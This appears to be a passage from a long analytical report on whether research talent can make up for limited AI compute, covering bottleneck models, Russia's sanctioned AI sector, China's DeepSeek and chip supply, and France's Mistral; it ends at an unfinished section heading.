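The survey would need careful wording, because questions about small changes reveal little about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 46% at an elasticity of 2 and by 33% at an elasticity of ½, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 4.3 at an elasticity of 2 but only by 1.8 at ½. A question about a tenfold increase would distinguish the two elasticities much better, but managers would have to imagine something none of them has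 seen.

### Bottlenecks in self-improving research

Several papers from 2026 study whether AI systems can speed up AI research even if the number of chips stays fixed. A state with plenty of talent and few chips faces a similar question, since in both cases research labor grows while compute stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues list five things that could hold AI research back: human researchers, experiment compute, compute for running AI researchers, data and training compute. They also show how progress can stall when only part of the work improves. Suppose a training run consists of two calculations that take equal compute. If researchers cut the compute for one almost to zero, the run still needs about half its original compute, because the mathematics that improved one calculation does not help with the other. Further work on the first calculation then gains almost nothing. The paper's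 rough estimate suggests that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although the effect is getting stronger.

Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, so no task can fully make up for another. In his simulations, progress accelerates without more chips or people 49% of the time. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute that tests their ideas, where Whitfill and Wu found the strongest bottleneck, so the 49% figure does not show that compute is unimportant. He took the elasticity from an economic model by Epoch AI rather than measuring it himself.

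*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious. It warns that AI self-improvement may fizzle out because methods of evaluating results cannot scale fast enough, or because the resources it needs grow explosively. Physical work, such as making better chips, can speed up only so much. The same limits apply to human talent, as in Soviet computing, where good designs accumulated faster than factories could build them.

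### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute is the only input to AI research. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

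They argue that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which grows when either training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows. Efficiency comes from experiments, and because ideas get harder to find, it keeps growing steadily only if experiment compute grows too. Both sources of progress therefore depend on compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

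They tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Across both families, one shared rate of improvement explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because developers had not increased training data in proportion.

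OpenAI's own spending forecasts implied that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. A model that can do a month-long task half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. These dates are probably too late, because Tadepalli cites a doubling time of 131 days for task length since 2023. The proportional relationship between compute growth and growth in task length matters more than the dates.

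Under the model, a state with few chips would stay a constant time behind the leader as long as its compute grew as fast. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate, so a state with a tenth of the compute would have a time horizon about a tenth as long. It would be 3.3 doublings behind, or about 23 months at the old rate, assuming it copied nothing. If its compute stopped growing, it would improve more and more slowly and fall further behind every year.

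Whitfill and colleagues leave talent out of their equation, so it cannot shorten this lag in their model. In an appendix they add the number of researchers, with an elasticity of 1. In that version, progress slows less if compute growth slows while the number of researchers keeps growing at its old rate. However, they consider it plausible that growth in both would slow together, since the same investment pays for both.

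### At the frontier and below it

None of these estimates comes from comparing countries with many chips to countries with few. Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself over time, and their data include only two years of DeepSeek, the closest thing they have to a compute-poor competitor. Even so, their two versions correspond fairly well to two goals a state might have.

A state that wants to compete at the frontier has to test ideas at the leader's scale. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and uses one for its final training run and nine for experiments, roughly as OpenAI did in 2024. A state with one unit could do the same final run but would have no compute left for experiments. The near-zero elasticity is more relevant for this state, and extra mathematicians would help it very little. It could use smaller experiments, but it would have to guess how far their results carry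 over to a large model, while the leader could check.

A state that aims for a model a tenth the size is in a much better position. It could spend 0.1 units on the final run and 0.9 on experiments, enough to run as many experiments at its own scale as the leader runs at the frontier. Its researchers can also start from published methods and open-weight models. The raw-compute elasticity of about 2.6 is a better guide here, although it may still be too high because it is so sensitive to the price of compute. This is the relevant case for judging whether talent can help a state cross a fixed danger threshold.

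Copying does not remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI expected companies that learn from the frontier to be able to spend less on experiments and more on final runs. MiniMax's budget fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Epoch AI also notes that even a state that knew a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. The state would first have to work out which details mattered.

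A state with 1% of the leader's compute also benefits from aiming for a smaller model, since it can run as many experiments on a model a hundredth the size as the leader can on its full-size model. Its talent would then be useful, but what it could do with the result depends on how capable a model of that size can be.

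## How far has Russia got in AI with few chips?

Russia is the closest thing to a repeat of the Soviet experiment. It inherited the mathematical schools and the olympiad tradition, Western sanctions keep advanced chips from its companies, and its own factories cannot make substitutes. Mikron, the chipmaker in Zelenograd, can reliably make chips only at the 90- to 180-nanometre level, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), an overview of Russian AI on a Chinese business site. Leading manufacturers introduced chips at those levels between about 1999 and 2004. Russia hopes to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, which would still leave it several generations behind today's AI chips.

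Russian developers started with some good foreign machines. The search company Yandex has three supercomputers, the most powerful of which is named after Alexey Chervonenkis. Sber, the country's largest bank, has two, Christofari and Christofari Neo. All five predate the heavy sanctions of 2022 and run mainly on Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips, which came out in 2017 and 2020. The Chervonenkis has since dropped out of the world's top 100 supercomputers. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, said in 2026 that he was trying to buy Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips, but Chinese technology companies want them too.

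### What the old chips can train

In 2022 Yandex trained YaLM-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, for 65 days on 800 A100 chips, according to the cloud provider immers.cloud. Four years later the company published AliceAI-Foundation-80B, which Darth Sahara (2026) describes in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* on the Russian technology site iXBT. The model is a "mixture of experts" that has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Its main training stage covered 17.5 trillion tokens.

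At six operations per active parameter per token, that stage took about 3 × 10²³ operations. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H800, so 800 of them running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about two months. Yandex could therefore have done the main run on the hardware it used in 2022.

Working out what to train takes more compute than the final training run. If the final run took a tenth of the project's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would have kept the same 800 chips busy for around 20 months. Yandex has more chips than that, but its search engine, voice assistant and cloud customers also use them.

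### Russian weights, Chinese weights and Chinese designs

Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters. Starting from another developer's open weights takes much less compute, because most of the training has already been done. Russian companies have built models both ways.

| Model | Developer | Released | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | October 2025 | another developer's open weights |
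| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | November 2025 | from scratch, on a design like DeepSeek V3's |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | July 2026 | Sber's modified version of that design |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | Yandex | September 2026 | from scratch |

Alice AI LLM is built on an open model that LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* does not name. That model is probably Alibaba's Qwen, because Alice AI LLM has 235 billion parameters, the same number as Qwen3 235B, which Yandex's *Common instance models* lists among the models on the company's cloud. When Yandex returned to full pretraining, its engineers had to rebuild their training data. They doubled the amount of factual web text and built a mathematics collection of 27 billion tokens, keeping about one part in 140,000 of the material they searched.

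*GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, by salute-developers, describes Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra as "inspired by DeepSeek V3". Sber's developers adopted three of DeepSeek's main ideas, including the mixture of experts and a method that compresses the model's working memory, but trained the parameters themselves. The training text included about 5.5 trillion tokens written by AI models. If some of those models were foreign, GigaChat learned from them even though it started from random parameters.

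GigaChat 3.5 Ultra contains more original engineering. Ordinary attention compares each new token with a stored record of all the earlier ones, so the record grows with the length of the text. Sber replaced some of the model's ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. The new model needs about a quarter as much memory per token for this purpose as the previous one, and has 432 billion parameters, down from about 700 billion. Sber made it free to users and open to developers, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026).

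Another company, T-Tech, built its first T-pro model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as its developers explain in *T-pro-it-1.0*. They continued pretraining it on mostly Russian text, with a first stage of 100 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of what Yandex used to train its model from scratch.

Politics now favours the expensive route. Huxiu reports that in July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill that creates a category for "sovereign" foundation models, whose developers, data and data centres must all be Russian. This gives companies a reason to stress how much of a model is their own.

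### What the developers say

Gref told a Sber conference in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones because their developers had less compute, according to Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). He said Chinese developers can test many designs, settings and training methods in parallel, and that the number of such experiments largely determines how fast they improve. He thought Russian work was otherwise as good. He also put China about six months behind the United States, for the same reason.

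Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI at Sber, gave similar figures in October, putting the gap at about six months with China and perhaps twelve with the best American models. He named access to advanced chips as the main cause in an interview reported by the state broadcaster (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). He also said his team was competitive with the best research groups in the world and worked perhaps 100 times more cheaply.

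Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, was gloomier. At a security conference on 29 September he agreed with Gref that conditions were very difficult, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). He expected unequal access to compute to hold Russia back. BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) reports that participants expected the gap to become more and more dramatic.

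These executives know their own laboratories, and their explanation fits the evidence that experiments are hard to replace with people. But they want more chips and they hired the researchers, so they have an interest in blaming the lag on chips.

### Checking the lag

Sber's own test results support a lag of more than six months behind China. In the scores published in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a Sber technical description, the version of GigaChat released in November 2025 averaged about 61% on a set of knowledge, mathematics and programming tests, while a DeepSeek model from March 2025 averaged 65%. By July 2026 Sber had nearly caught up with a newer DeepSeek model. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports an average of 60.1 on 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. That is a lag of seven months, or more if another Chinese model reached the same level earlier.

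The average overstates GigaChat's ability, because about half of the tests measure Russian-language ability or come from Sber's own comparisons. On the eight standard international tests, GigaChat averages 51.7 and DeepSeek 54.7. The largest difference is on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can finish jobs on a computer by typing commands. GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2.

The weakness seems to arise in post-training. Before post-training, GigaChat 3.5 averaged 71.9 on programming tests, compared with 65.6 for the comparable DeepSeek model. Afterwards, GigaChat was behind on both programming tests that Sber reports and on Terminal-Bench. A model learns to carry out long tasks by attempting each one many times, so a shortage of chips may hurt more here than in pretraining. Sber may also have started this kind of training later, since it describes it as the main addition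 in version 3.5.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, suggest a longer lag. In September 2026 Sber presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning. *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (Dexter, 2026) describes it as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, which were then 20 and 17 months old. Those ages measure the lag only roughly, because Sber had offered some reasoning in its web chatbot in 2025 and the new model may be better than those two.

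Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruAIME 2024* collects scores from December 2025 on a Russian version of an American mathematics contest. T-Tech's second T-pro model scored 70.4, close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at 70.6, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 80. Sber's GigaChat 2 Max scored 10.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9, but neither was a reasoning model. Still, Sber's model showed no visible benefit from Russia's mathematical tradition, even on contest problems in Russian. These results are for older models, and outside tests of the newest Russian models would settle more.

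Yandex's new model does much better on such contests. It tied with a Qwen model on the 2026 edition of the American contest and scored 96.9 on a Harvard–MIT one, against 87.9 for a rival. Both contests took place months before Yandex released the model, so the problems may have been in its training text. Yandex also compared it mainly with other models at the pretraining stage, and the company wrote two of the tests on which it did best.

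Customer usage is a measure of Russian models that their developers cannot choose. On Yandex's own AI platform, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for more than a third of the tokens customers used, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The newspaper attributes the demand to low cost and the ability to run the models on Russian servers. Russian models have, or could have, the same advantages, so many customers evidently find the Chinese ones better value.

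Russia probably lags the United States by more than twelve months. A lag of seven months behind China, plus the six months by which Gref said China trailed the United States, makes thirteen. Dubow (2025) judged in January that American models had reached the level of a new Russian model more than a year earlier, that they were better even at Russian, and that the gap was growing. The lag in months may not have changed much since, but AI now improves faster, so a year's lag means a larger difference in what the models can do.

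### Why following costs less

Frolov said that being behind lets Russian specialists spend much less. One reason is that a leader has to test many ideas that fail. DeepSeek's researchers had to find out whether their memory compression worked at full scale, and Sber's could then read that it did. A follower also benefits from a year of general progress in methods and can train on text from stronger models.

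To estimate the saving roughly, suppose again that the leader uses one unit of compute on its final run and nine on experiments. A year later, methods are about three times as efficient, so the follower's final run takes a third of a unit. If the follower needs only the same amount for experiments, it uses two-thirds of a unit in total, a 15-fold saving. Learning from a stronger model might reduce that further, to perhaps a fiftieth of the leader's compute. With lower salaries as well, Frolov's factor of 100 is on the high side but not absurd.

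In practice, followers seem to need more experiments than this. If final runs take the same share of research compute as they do at MiniMax and Z.ai, the saving before any distillation is only four- to sevenfold. The saving applies only to matching last year's model, so a company that wanted to overtake the leader would have to spend compute on its own failed experiments.

Frolov's two figures are also hard to reconcile if "100 times cheaper" means 1% of the compute. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab with 1% of its chips and equally efficient methods would be 24 months behind. Sber would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's to cut that lag to 12 months. It is more likely that Sber is getting help from other people's models, or is further behind than Frolov thinks.

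### The October strikes

Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on 8 October 2026, the day before Feshchuk's interview with Frolov appeared. Strikes on Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir followed on 9 and 11 October. Drones hit Sber's data centre and AI hub in Balakovo on 14 October, and a data centre that served the social network VKontakte on 18 October (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026). Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had not previously made such sites part of its air campaign.

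Yandex's data centre in Sasovo reportedly housed two of its three supercomputers, and the one in Vladimir housed the third. Yandex had not disclosed whether the Ukrainian strikes damaged any of them when Antoniuk (2026) reported on the third attack in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. The company had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but within four days it lost two completely and part of another.

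Ukrainian strikes in October hit three Yandex sites with a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, about 11% of Russia's data-centre total, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russia therefore probably has little more than a gigawatt for all purposes, and American companies are building single AI sites of that size. Most services were back by November, but full repairs could take up to six months.

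The share of AI compute at risk was surely much higher than 11%, since the strikes reached every site that housed a Yandex supercomputer. A country with few chips tends to keep them in a few places, and Russia cannot quickly buy replacements. Russian rules also require companies to store data in Russia, while Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries. Gref's and Frolov's estimates of the lag do not account for this damage.

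### War, emigration and a small market

Sanctions make Russia a useful test of talent without chips, but the war that led to them also drives talent away. The Moscow Times lists the exodus of skilled workers among the causes of Russia's labour shortage. Huxiu estimates that a leading algorithm specialist might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year in Moscow, and several times that, plus shares, in Silicon Valley. Neither source gives a number for the AI researchers who have left. Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh now runs Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of Yandex's foreign businesses and rents AI chips to customers abroad. The war has also drawn some of the engineers who stayed in Russia into work on drones, satellite images and electronic warfare.

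Russia is also short of money and electricity. Developers were already struggling to get enough power before the strikes. About 200 million people speak Russian, and many of them use Russian AI. Yandex's browser, which includes its assistant, has 71 million users a month. But Russian companies have few customers outside the Russian-speaking world, so they have less money to spend on the next model. A country of the same size with just as few chips would probably do better if it were at peace and had open markets.

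Russian companies have built on foreign work, which makes Russian talent look better than it would alone. Sber based GigaChat 3 on DeepSeek's published design, and T-Tech started from Alibaba's weights. Yandex trained YaLM-100B itself in 2022 but started Alice AI LLM from another developer's weights. This is probably why Russia's lag is about a year to a year and a half, whereas Ryad mainframes came out seven to eight years after IBM's. Soviet engineers also copied foreign designs, but they had to build the machines themselves. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models and methods, the Russian lag would probably grow, even if no more researchers left.

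## Does China's progress show that talent can make up for fewer chips?

Russian developers borrow designs and weights from Chinese companies, so it matters how those companies got close to the frontier. China is the strongest case for the claim that talent can replace compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. With about a seventh of the American total, Chinese laboratories have built models that stay within months of the best American ones.

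### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, also test models. CAISI (2026) examined V4 Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, and the news site The Decoder reported UK AISI's estimate. DeepSeek made its own estimate in a technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates the lag of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

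| Source | Models behind the American frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on reasoning tests | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | open-weight models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
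| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

After Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, some observers concluded that the gap with America had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government bodies, found the model significantly below the newest American models at hacking tasks. Public benchmarks probably overstate Kimi K3's abilities, and a lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence.

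A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month gap for open-weight models amounted to eight points on Epoch AI's index, the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What hardware DeepSeek had

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran. By 2024 it had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a long interview with Liang. ChinaTalk also repeats an analyst's guess that the company had more than 50,000 newer chips. Minutes of an investor meeting, leaked in July 2026, put the total much lower, at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

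DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg said it had not verified them (Fortune, 2026). If the figure of 20,000 is right, either the older guess was far too high, or many of the chips it counted belonged to the hedge fund or were a weaker type. The minutes also mention 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang reportedly said were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips.

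This hardware would be enough to train V4 Pro. Pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. Twenty thousand H800s running at a quarter of their peak speed could do that in about three weeks. If experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, they would occupy the same chips for another six or seven months.

### Mixture of experts

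In a mixture of experts, the design that Yandex and Sber also adopted, most layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, so pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took about a thirty-third of the arithmetic it would have taken with every parameter active.

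The true saving is smaller, because a much smaller ordinary model could have the same ability. DeepSeek made fairer comparisons in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMoE*. One of its mixture-of-experts models matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation, and in a preliminary test a larger one matched DeepSeek's own 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5%, a saving of 2.5 to 3.5 times. The developer also needs more memory and faster connections between chips, because the chips have to store the idle experts and send each token to whichever chips hold the experts it needs.

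### Latent attention

For each earlier token, a model stores a key, which it uses to compute the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, represents each token as 5,120 numbers. With ordinary attention, it would store a key and a value of that size, 10,240 numbers in all, for every token in each of its 60 layers.

For each token in each layer, DeepSeek's latent attention stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 that track the token's position, and computes the keys and values from them when needed. These 576 numbers are under 6% of what ordinary attention stores. At two bytes a number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 7 gigabytes with latent attention and about 123 with ordinary attention. An H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 123 would not fit on one chip.

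In V4, DeepSeek compressed the stored record further by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers the model then uses only the merged entries most relevant to the new token. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory. These methods mainly reduce the arithmetic and memory needed for inference, but they also help with post-training, since the model spends much of that stage generating answers.

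### Low-precision training

Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, mostly with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which an H800 can multiply twice as fast. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values, so rounding errors are a danger. DeepSeek gave each block of 128 × 128 parameters its own scale, so that a few large numbers would not force the small ones to round to zero, and kept higher precision for sums in which errors build up. In its trials, prediction error during training stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

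In V4 the experts' parameters have only four bits. This saves more memory but does not yet make the arithmetic faster on existing chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Meta used about 31 million hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability that came out five months earlier. The 11-fold difference overstates DeepSeek's advantage over the best American laboratories, because it is partly due to Meta's choice of a conventional design when Google was already using mixtures of experts. In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers were less efficient than the leaders, needing twice the compute because of weaker model designs and training, and twice again because they got less out of their data.

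### What the heads of Chinese laboratories say

Liang has consistently blamed chips. In 2024 he said the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In the 2026 minutes he attributed all the differences from American companies, in talent, models and applications, to computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind and said it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leaders' compute.

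He also said that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters for each token and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even with all of its roughly $7.4 billion in new funding. This seems somewhat exaggerated. With the same amount of text as V4, the final training run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 180 million H800-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $350 million, and adding nine times as much for experiments brings the total to $3.5 billion. Liang may have been including the cost of serving the model, or planning on training with more text.

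In The Low Down's (2026) translation, Liang also said that the gap in post-training comes mainly from high-quality hand-labelled data, and that time limits labelling more than money or chips do. Half of his core researchers were labelling data. He did not consider talent scarce, because he thought any shortage of trained people ends within two or three years, and he said that exploratory research needs mostly ideas and few chips.

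Other leaders broadly agree about compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei manager claimed in 2025 that Chinese chips had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei sells those chips.

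### Chips despite the export controls

The United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia slightly modified its chips to meet the limits, so DeepSeek could legally buy the H800 until the government tightened the rules a year later. Heim lists further failures of the controls in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A Chinese front company had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, enough for the equivalent of a million H100s. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked months early, and Chinese companies stockpiled enough for the next few years.

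Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence is a gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The TSMC dies and the smuggled chips together may account for more than half of China's AI compute.

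Since January 2026 the American government has considered case by case whether to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling 3 million of them in a year would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China has also restricted American chips, and the Institute for Progress expects it to keep doing so to protect demand for Chinese ones.

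### Industry and electricity

China can also make up for weaker chips by building a great many of them, which the Soviet Union could not do. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 of its Ascend chips into one machine. Each chip has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's best chip at the time, according to SemiAnalysis, but the machine has five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent and is almost twice as fast. It also uses several times as much electricity, but that matters less in China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States.

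In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham estimated that this took about 10²⁵ operations and a final run of about 33 days, which he considered feasible. Although LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, no Soviet factory ever delivered 50,000 matching processors to one customer.

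The limits are still severe. Ryan Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 trains models eight to ten times as fast as a recent Huawei chip. By his estimate, the final training run of a model like Kimi K3 would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Export controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit Huawei's output, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented.

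### Published research

V4 draws on a good deal of Western work. The transformer came from Google. The American researcher Keller Jordan and several colleagues developed Muon, the method V4 uses to adjust its parameters. Researchers at Meta published the technique of predicting several tokens at once. The modern mixture of experts comes from Google papers published from 2017 onwards.

DeepSeek improved these ideas and made them work together at scale, which took talent. Liang said that latent attention began as a young researcher's idea and that a team spent months getting it to work. Everyone who worked on V2 had trained in China, and most were recent graduates or doctoral students. The Soviet mathematicians who invented multigrid and momentum had nobody nearby with the machines or the reason to develop those methods in this way.

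### Distillation

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens through resellers and shared subscriptions that hid their identities, and that DeepSeek used the results to train V3 and its reasoning model R1. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

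They also acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique. DeepSeek uses it on its own models. It trains separate versions of V4 for mathematics, programming and other fields, then trains one model to imitate all of them.

Distillation probably mattered little for pretraining, since ten billion distilled tokens would be 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. But a small number of excellent answers can matter a great deal in post-training, where DeepSeek would otherwise pay people to write and label them. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. Distillation might also explain K3's weakness at hacking, since American companies try to stop their models from answering hacking requests.

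### Do the same methods help richer rivals?

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee was applying V2's training setup to his own models. Heim argues that this preserves the American advantage, because a company with ten times the chips can put every efficiency gain back into bigger models, more experiments and more users. He compares compute to factory equipment, because a company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product but cannot make as many or try out as many new ones.

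Some methods do help the side with less computing power more. Latent attention, for example, is especially useful on chips with little memory. Liang also thinks Chinese companies have a cost advantage because American ones have never had to work as hard to reduce costs. But anything that reduces the cost of a good answer also helps American companies, which earn far more from their customers, to serve more of them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

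A rough calculation suggests how much of DeepSeek's progress might be due to talent. Suppose again that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about 16 months behind, in the middle of Liang's range. If CAISI's figure of eight months is right, DeepSeek has about 22% of the leader's effective compute, so it gets around four times as much out of each chip as the leader does. Distillation could account for all of that advantage if Epoch AI's guess at the saving is right. On either figure, DeepSeek's researchers have kept up with the best methods but have not clearly surpassed them.

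### France

France has one of the strongest mathematical traditions in the world, plenty of nuclear electricity, and no American ban on buying chips. Its leading AI company, Mistral, was founded in Paris in 2023 by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A year earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, a model of almost the same size trained on fewer and weaker chips. Mistral compared its model mainly with Chinese open-weight models from earlier in 2025, which suggests Mistral was some months behind China and further behind the United States.

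France lacks scale. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, while France's share was marginal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will own only about 5% of AI compute in 2031. China has several large internet companies that buy chips by the tens of thousands, and investors including a battery manufacturer, a state fund and Tencent put billions into DeepSeek within a few months. French talent also has more ways to leave, since Google and Meta both employ many researchers in Paris.

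China is therefore better evidence for talent combined with industry than for talent alone. It has a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is a small share only compared with America's. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute behind frontier models. Talent helped China use its share to get within months of the frontier instead of years. France and Russia also have talented researchers, but they own far less compute, and neither has come as close to the frontier.

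## Could better theory make large amounts of compute unnecessary?

DeepSeek's researchers got a few times more out of each chip than most developers did. Some people think an undiscovered method could do thousands of times better, so that a small team with a few machines could match a company with a hundred thousand chips. Mathematicians have occasionally found methods that need far less computation, as Fedorenko did with multigrid. The main reason to expect another such method in AI is that the human brain learns so much with so little.

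### The argument from the brain

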